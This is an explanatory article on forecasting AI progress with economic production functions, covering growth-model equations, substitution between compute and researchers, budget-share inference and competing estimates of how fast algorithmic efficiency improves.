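# Modeling AI progress as a production function of compute, data and researcher labor

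## What does it mean to model AI progress as a production function?

A production function is an equation that relates the amount of output to the amounts of inputs used to produce it. Economists use production functions to study factories, industries and whole economies, and in recent years some forecasters have applied them to artificial intelligence. These forecasters assume that companies produce more capable AI systems, and better methods for building them, from computing power, researchers' work and data, all of which an outsider could in principle measure. They can then ask how AI progress would change if chips ran short or research staffs doubled. The approach depends on the contested assumption that the rate of new ideas in AI largely follows the effort and money put into finding them.

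An example from the economist Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) shows how the equations work. A firm's engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte hard disk drive. With that design, a $10 million factory and 100 workers, the firm makes 100,000 drives a year. If it builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, it can make 200,000 drives a year without redesigning the drive. If the engineers had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same kind of factory could make, the firm with two factories and 200 workers would have doubled every input and tripled the amount of storage it produces each year.

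Economists measure each input's effect by its elasticity, the percentage change in output when that input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the input doubles the output, as happens in Romer's example when factories and workers double together. Doubling the design hours raised the capacity of each drive by only half, for an elasticity of roughly 0.6.

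### The inputs and the two steps

Forecasters usually count four inputs to AI progress. Training compute (T) is the computation used to train a model that a company then releases or uses. Experiment compute (E) is the computation researchers use to test ideas, for instance by training two small models that differ in one detail and comparing them. Research labor (L) is the work of designing, coding and interpreting AI research, whether people or AI systems do it. Data (D) is the material a model learns from, such as text, code and practice problems.

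The word "compute" alone is therefore ambiguous, and it has become more so as AI systems are increasingly used as researchers, because those systems need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on the compute that runs AI researchers, and notes that other work on AI progress most often uses the word to mean training compute, and sometimes experiment compute.

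AI development is divided into research and training, much as Romer's firm was divided into a design office and a factory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate production function for each. Research uses labor and experiment compute to produce better algorithms. Training produces a model with certain capabilities from training compute, data and the algorithms known at the time. "Algorithms" here means the whole recipe for making a model, including its internal design and training procedure.

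People who say that more compute gives better AI often conflate two steps, training a model and discovering better algorithms. If a company with a fixed number of chips puts nearly all of them into one large training run, it gets a better model this year but learns little about how to build the next one. If it gives them to its researchers for experiments, it has less to sell this year, but their discoveries will improve every later run. Like Romer's disk-drive design, an algorithm can be used any number of times once the company has paid to find it, whereas the company has to pay for the computation in each training run.

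Cunningham and colleagues think it is unclear how human researchers, AI systems and experiments combine in the research step, partly because it is also unclear how human and AI researchers differ. They argue that the elasticity is enough for their purposes, and that researchers might be able to measure it without knowing the full equation.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

To connect the two steps, forecasters need to measure how good the algorithms are. They use algorithmic efficiency (A), the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the compute needed halves, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms reduced the training compute needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text by a factor of 700, or a factor of about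 2.5 per year.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company trains a new model with ten times the compute of its last one, using algorithms that are three times as efficient. Effective compute has risen thirtyfold, so the new model should perform about as well as one trained with the old algorithms on thirty times the original compute.

One way to measure the improvement is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability that the research group Epoch AI fits from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase adds about 22 points. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points.

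Multiplying the two quantities makes sense only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which is often not the case. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that much past progress has come from scale-dependent improvements, which are algorithmic changes whose benefit grows with the amount of training compute. Describing such a change as "three times as efficient" is meaningful only if the scale is specified.

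Forecasters seldom observe algorithmic efficiency, A, directly. They usually infer it from the gain in capabilities that growth in training compute does not explain, much as economists infer technological progress from the growth that capital and labor do not explain. This estimate combines the effects of new architectures, cleaner data and many small fixes. A smooth rise in A is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that progress is itself smooth.

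### The rival picture: progress that waits for insight

Many people who know the field well instead think that the most important steps are conceptual, and that no budget controls when they come. On this view, money buys larger models and steady refinement of existing methods, but those methods have limits, and progress beyond them has to wait for a new idea.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, was willing to sketch the likely evolution of AI over the next decade but called the breakthroughs that would lead to general-purpose AI much harder to predict. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related point using the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions. Szilard warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could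 not have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years. Nobody had commissioned Szilard's insight, but once he had it, the Manhattan Project turned it into a bomb by spending on an enormous scale.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, applied a version of this view to current AI in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026. He predicted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what AI can do.

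Some of the apparent disagreement disappears because a production function allows for discoveries that arrive unpredictably. If having more researchers run more experiments makes a breakthrough more likely in any given year, the average pace of progress still depends on the inputs, and luck affects only when each breakthrough happens. Anyone who disagrees has to argue that spending barely changes the odds, perhaps because breakthroughs depend on a rare kind of judgment or on a question that nobody has thought to ask yet.

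Even if effort produces ideas, a production function may also not capture all of them. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, an early and influential forecast of this type, assumed that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later algorithms only reduce that amount. Such a model can't represent an idea that makes possible something no amount of compute could have achieved before.

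### What happens when spending rises, stops or shifts

On the input-driven view, higher spending on AI research should speed up progress, though usually less than proportionally, because teams duplicate each other's work and the easier discoveries are made first. On the insight-driven view, a larger budget brings more refinement and bigger models but gives no particular reason to expect the next conceptual advance sooner.

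On the input-driven view, progress continues but slows if spending stops growing. When each proportional gain is harder than the last, a research effort of constant size delivers a smaller percentage improvement every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a milder case, in which compute keeps growing at half its former rate. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take humans. In the basic model, the only research input is experiment compute, which grows about as fast as training compute. Halving the growth rate of both halves the growth rate of the time horizon. When the model also includes research labor that keeps growing, the growth rate of the time horizon still falls by about 45%. More hiring makes up for little of the slowdown in this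 calculation because compute is an input to both training and research.

The loss could be more severe if better algorithms need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithmic improvements help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, so once compute stops growing, capabilities eventually stall however much the algorithms improve. They also give a reason to doubt that this case is realistic. Laboratories may have found algorithms suited to ever larger runs because they expected such runs, and might have looked for other kinds if they had expected to stay small. On the insight-driven view, a freeze would slow refinement but might not delay a breakthrough, which might need few chips.

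Spending can also shift from one input to another while the total stays the same. On the input-driven view, the effect depends on the elasticities and on how easily one input replaces another. Moving chips from experiments to a final training run increases capability now but slows algorithmic progress later. The slowdown may be greater than it seems if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the models they are meant to improve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this possibility, in which a company that makes its final run ten times larger without adding research compute can run only a tenth as many experiments near full size. On the insight-driven view, such reallocations matter less than whether anyone is free to work on an unfashionable question.

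### From growth economics to AI forecasting

Economists had changed their view of technology in general in a similar way. In the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, technology improved at a rate set outside the model. Productivity rose "without anyone taking any actions", as the economist Charles Jones writes in *Paul Romer* (2019). Romer's 1990 paper made technological change the result of deliberate investment. In his equation, the stock of ideas grows at a percentage rate proportional to the skilled labor in research, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate.

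Romer's model did not fit the data. In rich countries, the resources going into research had risen enormously over decades while productivity growth had stayed roughly steady. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) kept Romer's premise that research produces growth, but changed the equation so that constant research effort no longer sustains a constant growth rate. Steady growth instead requires ever-increasing research effort, and the long-run rate depends on outside factors such as population growth. Economists call models of this type semi-endogenous.

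Within a few years, AI forecasting made the same shift as growth economics, from treating technical progress as a given trend to modeling it as a result of research. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report estimated when AI might match human abilities by comparing the compute this would require with the compute developers were likely to have. Cotra treated algorithmic progress much as Solow had treated technology, as a steady trend that lowered the compute required each year, with some separate allowance for breakthroughs. Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes replacing that trend with semi-endogenous equations, in which algorithmic progress depends on research spending. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the whole economy, also derives its gains in software and hardware from research and development. Cunningham and colleagues start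 from the 1995 Jones model and add AI systems to the research labor.

If a model takes the trend in algorithmic progress as given, its forecast of that progress is the same whether research budgets triple or collapse, and whether people or machines do the research. With a production function, the forecasts differ across these cases, which are the ones people now most want to know about.

Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast shows how much the assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters. A 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that her guesses about spending and the price of compute were roughly correct and attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. She assumed it would improve efficiency by about 30% a year, while later estimates put the gain at about 200%. Over a decade, the lower rate multiplies efficiency by about 14 and the higher one by about 59,000.

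Davidson's model explained the trend, but according to the retrospective, it also had effective compute growing far too slowly. The model moved the median date for AI able to do essentially all cognitive work from 2053 to 2043, partly because it allowed for AI speeding up research. When John Crox reran it in 2025 with Epoch AI's measured growth rates, the date moved to 2030.

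## How does the equation turn research inputs into better algorithms?

Most models that treat algorithmic progress as the product of research rely on a single equation, which descends from the 1995 growth model by Jones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses it in this form:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(E, L)^λ

The left side, dA/dt, is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency A rises. F(E, L) is research effort, which combines experiment compute E and research labor L into a single number. The constant θ (theta) converts effort into progress, and its size depends on the units. The exponent φ (phi) determines how the algorithms a laboratory already has affect its next improvement, and λ (lambda) determines how progress changes when more research goes on at once. Economists call the equation a law of motion because it gives the speed at which a quantity changes.

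Forecasters usually want the percentage growth of A, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = θ · F^λ / A^(1−φ)

More effort raises the growth rate. If φ is below 1, past success lowers it, because A is then in the denominator.

### Easy gains and duplicated work

Two opposing forces determine φ. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls the first "standing on shoulders", meaning that earlier discoveries make today's researchers more productive. In an AI laboratory, a training method that halves the compute needed for a run also lets researchers run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. The second force is that earlier discoveries leave fewer for later researchers to make, which Jones compares to a fishing pond where each catch leaves fewer fish for the next person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples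 of AI gains that researchers have already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

If φ is 0, the two forces cancel, and a given amount of research always adds the same absolute amount to A. Going from 100 to 101 then takes as much work as going from 1 to 2, so doubling A from 100 takes a hundred times as much work as doubling it from 1. If φ is 0.5, doubling A from 100 takes ten times as much work as doubling it from 1, and if φ is 1, both doublings take the same amount of work. When economists write that ideas are getting harder to find, they usually mean that φ is below 1. This can be true even when φ is above 0 and each researcher adds more to A every year in absolute terms.

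The duplication penalty λ describes how much progress speeds up when more research is done at the same time. Doubling the pace of progress takes twice the effort if λ is 1 and four times the effort if λ is 0.5. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) calls the loss from duplication "stepping on toes" and distinguishes accidental duplication, in which two researchers unknowingly make the same improvement, from deliberate races to be first. Both could happen in AI, where rival companies keep their results secret and two teams within one company may test the same change to a training recipe.

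The notation varies between papers. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) and several later papers use β (beta) for 1 − φ, so a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. *GATE* uses φ for what the others call β, so its default value for software, 0.32, corresponds to a φ of 0.68 in the notation used here.

### Steady growth

Suppose A grows at a constant percentage rate. The right side of the growth equation must then be constant too, so F^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^(1−φ). Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power. Writing g for the growth rate of A and n for the growth rate of F, this gives

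λ · n = (1 − φ) · g, and therefore g / n = λ / (1 − φ) = r

The ratio r, called the returns to research, combines the two exponents into one number that a forecaster can estimate from the growth rates of A and effort. When φ is below 1, A's growth rate tends toward r times the growth rate of effort. If A has been growing faster than that, the denominator rises faster than the numerator and progress slows. If A has been growing more slowly, progress speeds up.

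The simplest case has λ = 1 and φ = 0, so that r = 1. If research effort triples every year, A also triples every year and rises 243-fold in five years. Suppose instead that effort stops growing at the start of those five years, when A is 1 and growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. A is then rising by about 1.1 per year (the natural logarithm of 3), and because φ is 0, constant effort keeps adding that amount each year. After five years A is about 6.5, so the same gain of 1.1 improves the algorithms by only 17% in the sixth year.

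A one-time increase in the budget raises the growth rate of A only temporarily. Suppose effort doubles at the start and then triples every year as before. In the first year, A rises fivefold instead of threefold. It rises 3.4-fold in the second year, and by the fifth it is again growing almost exactly threefold. The laboratory's algorithms end up twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and that lead persists. To raise the growth rate permanently, the laboratory would have to more than triple its effort every year.

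Two laboratories with the same r can respond differently to a freeze. If λ and φ are both 0.5, r is again 1, and tripling effort every year again triples A every year. But over a five-year freeze A rises 14-fold, compared with 6.5-fold in the first case. Past data on steady growth can't distinguish the two cases, because such data determine only r. Forecasting the effect of a stall in chip supplies or a sudden jump in effort therefore requires separate values for λ and φ, which are much harder to estimate than r.

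When φ and λ both equal 1, this is Romer's 1990 equation. If φ is above 1, progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff. Economists have mostly found values of φ below 1. The dispute about AI is over how far below 1 it is, and what changes when better algorithms add to the research labor.

### Combining researchers and compute

Economists generally use one of two forms for the function F, and in both of them doubling all inputs doubles effort. Cunningham and colleagues point out that assuming this property, called constant returns to scale, doesn't restrict the model, because effort has no natural units and the exponent λ can account for any gain or loss from size.

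The Cobb-Douglas form multiplies the inputs together:

F = E^γ · L^(1−γ)

The weight γ (gamma) is the elasticity of effort with respect to compute, and 1 − γ is the elasticity with respect to labor. With equal weights of one half, doubling the researchers while the chips stay the same multiplies effort by the square root of 2, or 1.41. A hundred times the researchers gives ten times the effort. Effort can keep growing without limit, but each further gain of the same size requires adding more researchers than the last.

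*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits a Cobb-Douglas function to measures of AI research output over five decades, with weights of 0.2 on computing resources and 0.8 on labor. Doubling labor therefore raises output by 74%, while doubling computing resources raises it by only 15%. The paper still treats Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, as the main driver of progress. This is consistent with the weights because computing resources grew much faster than labor. With labor held fixed, a millionfold increase in computing resources multiplies output by about 16.

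The second form, constant elasticity of substitution or CES, adds the inputs after raising each to a power:

F = [γ · E^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much a cost-conscious firm changes its mix of inputs when their relative price changes. If researchers become 1% more expensive compared with chips, the firm raises its ratio of chips to researchers by σ percent. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, which makes ρ (rho) positive, and complements when σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative. When σ is exactly 1, CES becomes Cobb-Douglas.

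The sign of ρ matters a great deal when one input far exceeds the other. If ρ is negative and labor grows without limit, the term L^ρ shrinks toward zero. With compute fixed at 1 and equal weights, effort then approaches a ceiling of (1/2)^(1/ρ). That ceiling is 32 when ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) and about 5.7 when ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses these figures to show what common estimates from other industries would imply for AI.

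| Researchers, with compute fixed | Effort, Cobb-Douglas | Effort, ρ = −0.2 | Effort, ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 times | 100 | 15 | 5.3 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

The choice of formula makes little difference when staff doubles, but at 10,000 times the labor, the results range from about 5 to 100. A company whose mix of people and chips has changed only modestly would therefore struggle to tell from its own records which formula applies. Forethought raises a similar objection to borrowing estimates from manufacturing. Those studies often observe the ratio of labor to capital changing by only about a factor of two, and economists use CES partly because it is mathematically convenient.

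These ceilings apply to research effort, and they are the same for the pace of algorithmic progress only if λ is 1. At λ = 0.5, a 32-fold ceiling on effort becomes a ceiling of about 5.7-fold on the pace. The ceilings also depend on the weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds instead of one half, the ceiling on effort falls from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4.

### What a research budget reveals

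If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, its accounts provide information about the weights. Suppose it spends $60 million a year on experiment compute and $40 million on researchers. If the last dollar spent on compute raised research effort more than the last dollar spent on researchers, the laboratory could do more research for the same money by moving a dollar from salaries to compute. The split is therefore efficient only when the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of effort. One percent more compute costs $600,000 and one percent more research labor costs $400,000, so at an efficient split the extra compute raises effort by 1.5 times as much as the extra labor. Under constant returns, one percent more of both inputs raises effort by one percent, so the elasticities are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the budget shares.

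In symbols, let p be the price of a unit of compute and w the wage. A firm that reaches a given level of effort at the lowest cost chooses E and L so that

(∂F/∂E) / p = (∂F/∂L) / w

Rearranging gives

pE / wL = (E · ∂F/∂E) / (L · ∂F/∂L)

The left side is the ratio of spending on the two inputs. Dividing the top and bottom of the right side by F gives the ratio of the two elasticities. Under constant returns, the elasticities add up to 1, so each one equals its input's share of spending.

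In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) apply this result to OpenAI. The company's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts the compute share at 59%. Counting only research staff, including their equity, and using a broader definition of research spending raises the share to about 75%. They settle on 67%.

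Accounts from two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026 point to a similar figure. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half. Some of that compute went to training the final models and doesn't belong in E. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took about 23% of this compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai over roughly the same period. Without those runs, compute makes up about 70% of the combined spending on compute and staff at each company. The figure is rough because the staff costs include people who do no research and the remaining compute includes work such as generating synthetic data.

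These shares are far from the weight of 0.2 that fits five decades of research output. The weight describes the output of a whole field, while the shares describe the budgets of a few companies. But if compute's share of research spending has risen over time, that counts against Cobb-Douglas, which implies that spending shares stay the same when prices change.

Once the shares are known, the growth rate of research effort can be calculated as the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI since late 2022, compute spending grows about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold. With weights of 0.67 and 0.33, effort grows about 3.2-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of effort then gives an estimate of r, even if the full shape of F is unknown.

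A company's budget reveals the elasticities at its current mix of inputs but contains no information about σ. To estimate σ, an economist has to observe how the mix changes as prices change. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, its share of the budget rises if the two are substitutes and falls if they are complements. Inferring elasticities from budgets also requires that companies choose their inputs well and can buy what they choose. Cunningham and colleagues accept that firms may choose badly, but argue that the shares would still show what a firm believes each input is worth. Shortages are a more awkward problem, because if a laboratory wants more chips at the going price and can't get them, its last dollar of compute is worth more than its last dollar of salary, and compute's share of spending understates its elasticity.

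### What the equation assumes

Under this equation, smooth inputs produce smooth progress, but real progress can jump. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, improved gradually for years and then leapt ahead in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. Erdil and colleagues allow for such jumps by replacing the steady flow of improvements with a random process. Research effort sets the speed of this process, so doubling effort (at λ = 1) makes the same random sequence of small gains and leaps play out in half the time. The estimates of λ, φ and r then depend substantially on the kind of randomness a researcher assumes.

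The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. At λ = 0.5, a millionfold increase in effort would at first speed up progress a thousandfold, compressing a year of discoveries into about nine hours. Many single experiments take longer than that, and some discoveries have to wait for the results of others. Ho and Whitfill note that the original model described whole economies, in which inputs and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas forecasters now apply it to inputs that might grow by orders of magnitude. They describe a variant by the economist Phil Trammell in which research effort and existing software quality are complements, so a sudden increase in researchers can't multiply A immediately. This variant is more plausible but harder to estimate.

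A third assumption is that the researchers counted in L are interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. With λ = 1 and equal Cobb-Douglas weights, a company with fixed compute would need 36 times as many median researchers to match that. At ρ = −0.4, no number of them would be enough, because adding researchers alone could make progress at most 5.7 times as fast. The survey is small and its answers are guesses, but they suggest that a headcount can miss much of what research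 labor contributes.

Finally, the equation treats the quality of algorithms as one number, A, although the benefit of many improvements depends on scale. A method that worked well for a model the size of GPT-2 may work badly for a much larger one, so A could even fall as companies scale up, which the equation doesn't allow. Erdil and colleagues add that an innovation may help on a narrow benchmark while doing little for a broad one. The meaning of φ also depends on how A is measured, and would change if A were replaced by the ECI, which behaves like the logarithm of A. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure of A that should eventually grow exponentially when research inputs do.

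## How are the inputs and the progress measured?

Estimating the returns to research, r, requires the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort, both of which are uncertain. Outsiders can at least count employees and chips, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency from AI models' performance and training compute.

### Efficiency as a residual

Suppose a company's new model scores 15 points higher on the ECI than its model from a year earlier, and that the company used three times as much training compute. At the slope of 6.5 points that Cunningham and colleagues use, tripling the compute explains 7.1 of the 15 points, and the other 7.9 are the residual. With the old algorithms, the company would have had to multiply its compute by a further 3.4 to gain those 7.9 points, so A has risen 3.4-fold.

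The estimated growth of A is sensitive to the slope. If the slope is 5 points instead of 6.5, the extra compute explains only 5.5 points and A has risen 6.7-fold. Researchers estimate the slope by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, but those models usually differ in other ways too. If the companies with the most compute also have the best algorithms, researchers will attribute some of the algorithms' effect to compute, making the estimated slope too steep and the estimated growth of A too low. Both errors are reversed if newcomers with small budgets have the better algorithms.

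Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the residual comes from better data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trace much of it to scale-dependent improvements.

### The first estimates

One way to avoid the slope is to fix a level of performance and find the least compute needed to reach it each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image classifiers in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the current wave of interest in the field. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from existing open-source code, and counted the arithmetic operations each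 one needed to match that accuracy.

By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law would have made chips only 11 times as efficient over the same seven years. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as much compute, so the net gain was 4.3-fold. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as much compute per pass.

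Even this direct method depends on choices about training. Hernandez and Brown changed how quickly the later networks reduced the size of their adjustments as they learned, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. AlexNet had come within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The method also measures only how much less compute an old ability requires, and Hernandez and Brown thought that new abilities were probably a larger part of progress.

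Language models differ too much in size and training data for such a simple comparison. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted an equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores at predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and training data:

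error = k + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, and D is the amount of training text. The terms k, a, b, α and β are constants, with k being the error that would remain however large the model and its training data. Ho and colleagues assumed that algorithmic progress multiplies N and D by fixed factors every year, so that a model from 2020 performs like a larger model from 2015 trained on more text. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency add up to the growth rate of A. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, A would double every eight months.

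They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose among them by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, A doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is growth of about 2.7-fold a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to three.

Ho and colleagues estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023 by combining the ten best versions, which implied slightly faster progress. But the data contain no direct example of a gain even half that large. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, and they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to scaling and the rest to algorithms. The split is imprecise partly because models grew larger while algorithms improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Researchers may also have chosen more favorable ways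 of testing their models over the years.

### One scale for many benchmarks

An error rate on Wikipedia text captures little of what recent models gain from practice on mathematics and coding problems. Benchmarks test such abilities directly, but new models often reach the top of a benchmark within months, after which it can't distinguish a good model from a better one. The ECI combines many benchmarks to get around this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the underlying equation:

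score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Each model has a capability c, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. When c equals d, the model scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, and a model four units above it scores 98%. Further improvement then barely changes the score, so detecting it requires a harder benchmark. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if enough other models were tested on both benchmarks.

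The researchers estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They used no information about release dates or training compute, which makes the index useful for measuring A. Assuming that capability rises with compute would have fixed in advance how much of the improvement compute explains. Although the estimates didn't use release dates, they show the most capable models improving at a fairly steady 0.55 units a year. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI converts the units into larger numbers for the published ECI.

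A single number can't capture how a model's performance varies across benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. An estimate of A therefore depends somewhat on which benchmarks go into the index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the ECI switched in November 2026 to a Bayesian version of its statistical model, which gives better-justified uncertainty ranges.

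### Why the newer figures are higher

Most recent estimates are well above threefold a year. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 study and the ECI, gave a best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His guess covers the whole training process, and he gave an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

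| Estimate | What it covers | Growth of A per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
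| MIRI (2025) | Models catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Most of the ranges come from Epoch AI's compilation. The range for the 2024 study uses updated data, which makes it much wider than the range in the original paper, but the central estimate is the same.

The estimates differ partly because the 2024 study covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies have since made large gains in post-training, for instance by training models on problems with checkable answers. Anthropic once put post-training progress at threefold a year, though it called the figure informal and gave no reasoning for it. Multiplying that by threefold for pre-training gives ninefold. Even the estimates that include post-training capture it poorly, because companies publish little about how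 much compute it uses. The tenfold figure is therefore partly a judgment.

The methods differ too. MIRI draws a line through the models that reached a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model. Such lines often rest on a handful of points, so they can be badly wrong. Epoch AI illustrates this with GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4 and which performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If training efficiency kept improving fivefold every month, it would rise more than 200 million-fold in a year.

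A follower can also use the leader's model, which helps explain why catch-up estimates are so high. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the original model, BERT, using 3% of its training compute. The usual accounting counts only that 3%, since somebody else has already trained the larger model. In the law of motion, however, A stands for the discoveries of the leading laboratories. Distillation can't produce a model more capable than any that exists, so estimates that include distilled models may overstate how fast the frontier is advancing.

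The statistical methods have a different weakness. They typically assume that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the growth rate in one of Ho's papers as much as nine times too high, an objection Ho called potentially devastating. The assumption could also make such estimates too low, as the example with the slope suggests.

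Agreement between estimates is also weak evidence that they are right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates that fall between threefold and fourfold a year. One is from the 2024 study, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the third infers efficiency from the falling prices of openly available models. These measure different things, so their agreement could be a coincidence.

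OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute, which implies that efficiency grew twofold to fivefold a year. But growth of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe if the gains came only from algorithms, since the two models have fairly similar designs. The evidence supports growth of several-fold a year but is too weak to settle whether the figure is three or ten.

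### Compute and researchers

Companies' spending gives a measure of compute, but published totals seldom separate experiment compute from training compute. Josh You of Epoch AI separated the two for OpenAI in October 2025. According to press reports of documents shown to investors, in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on running models for its customers, and $1 billion on research compute. The research figure was an accounting charge that spread a larger cost over "multiple years". If the period was two years, the full research cost was $2 billion, which brings the total for research and development to $5 billion.

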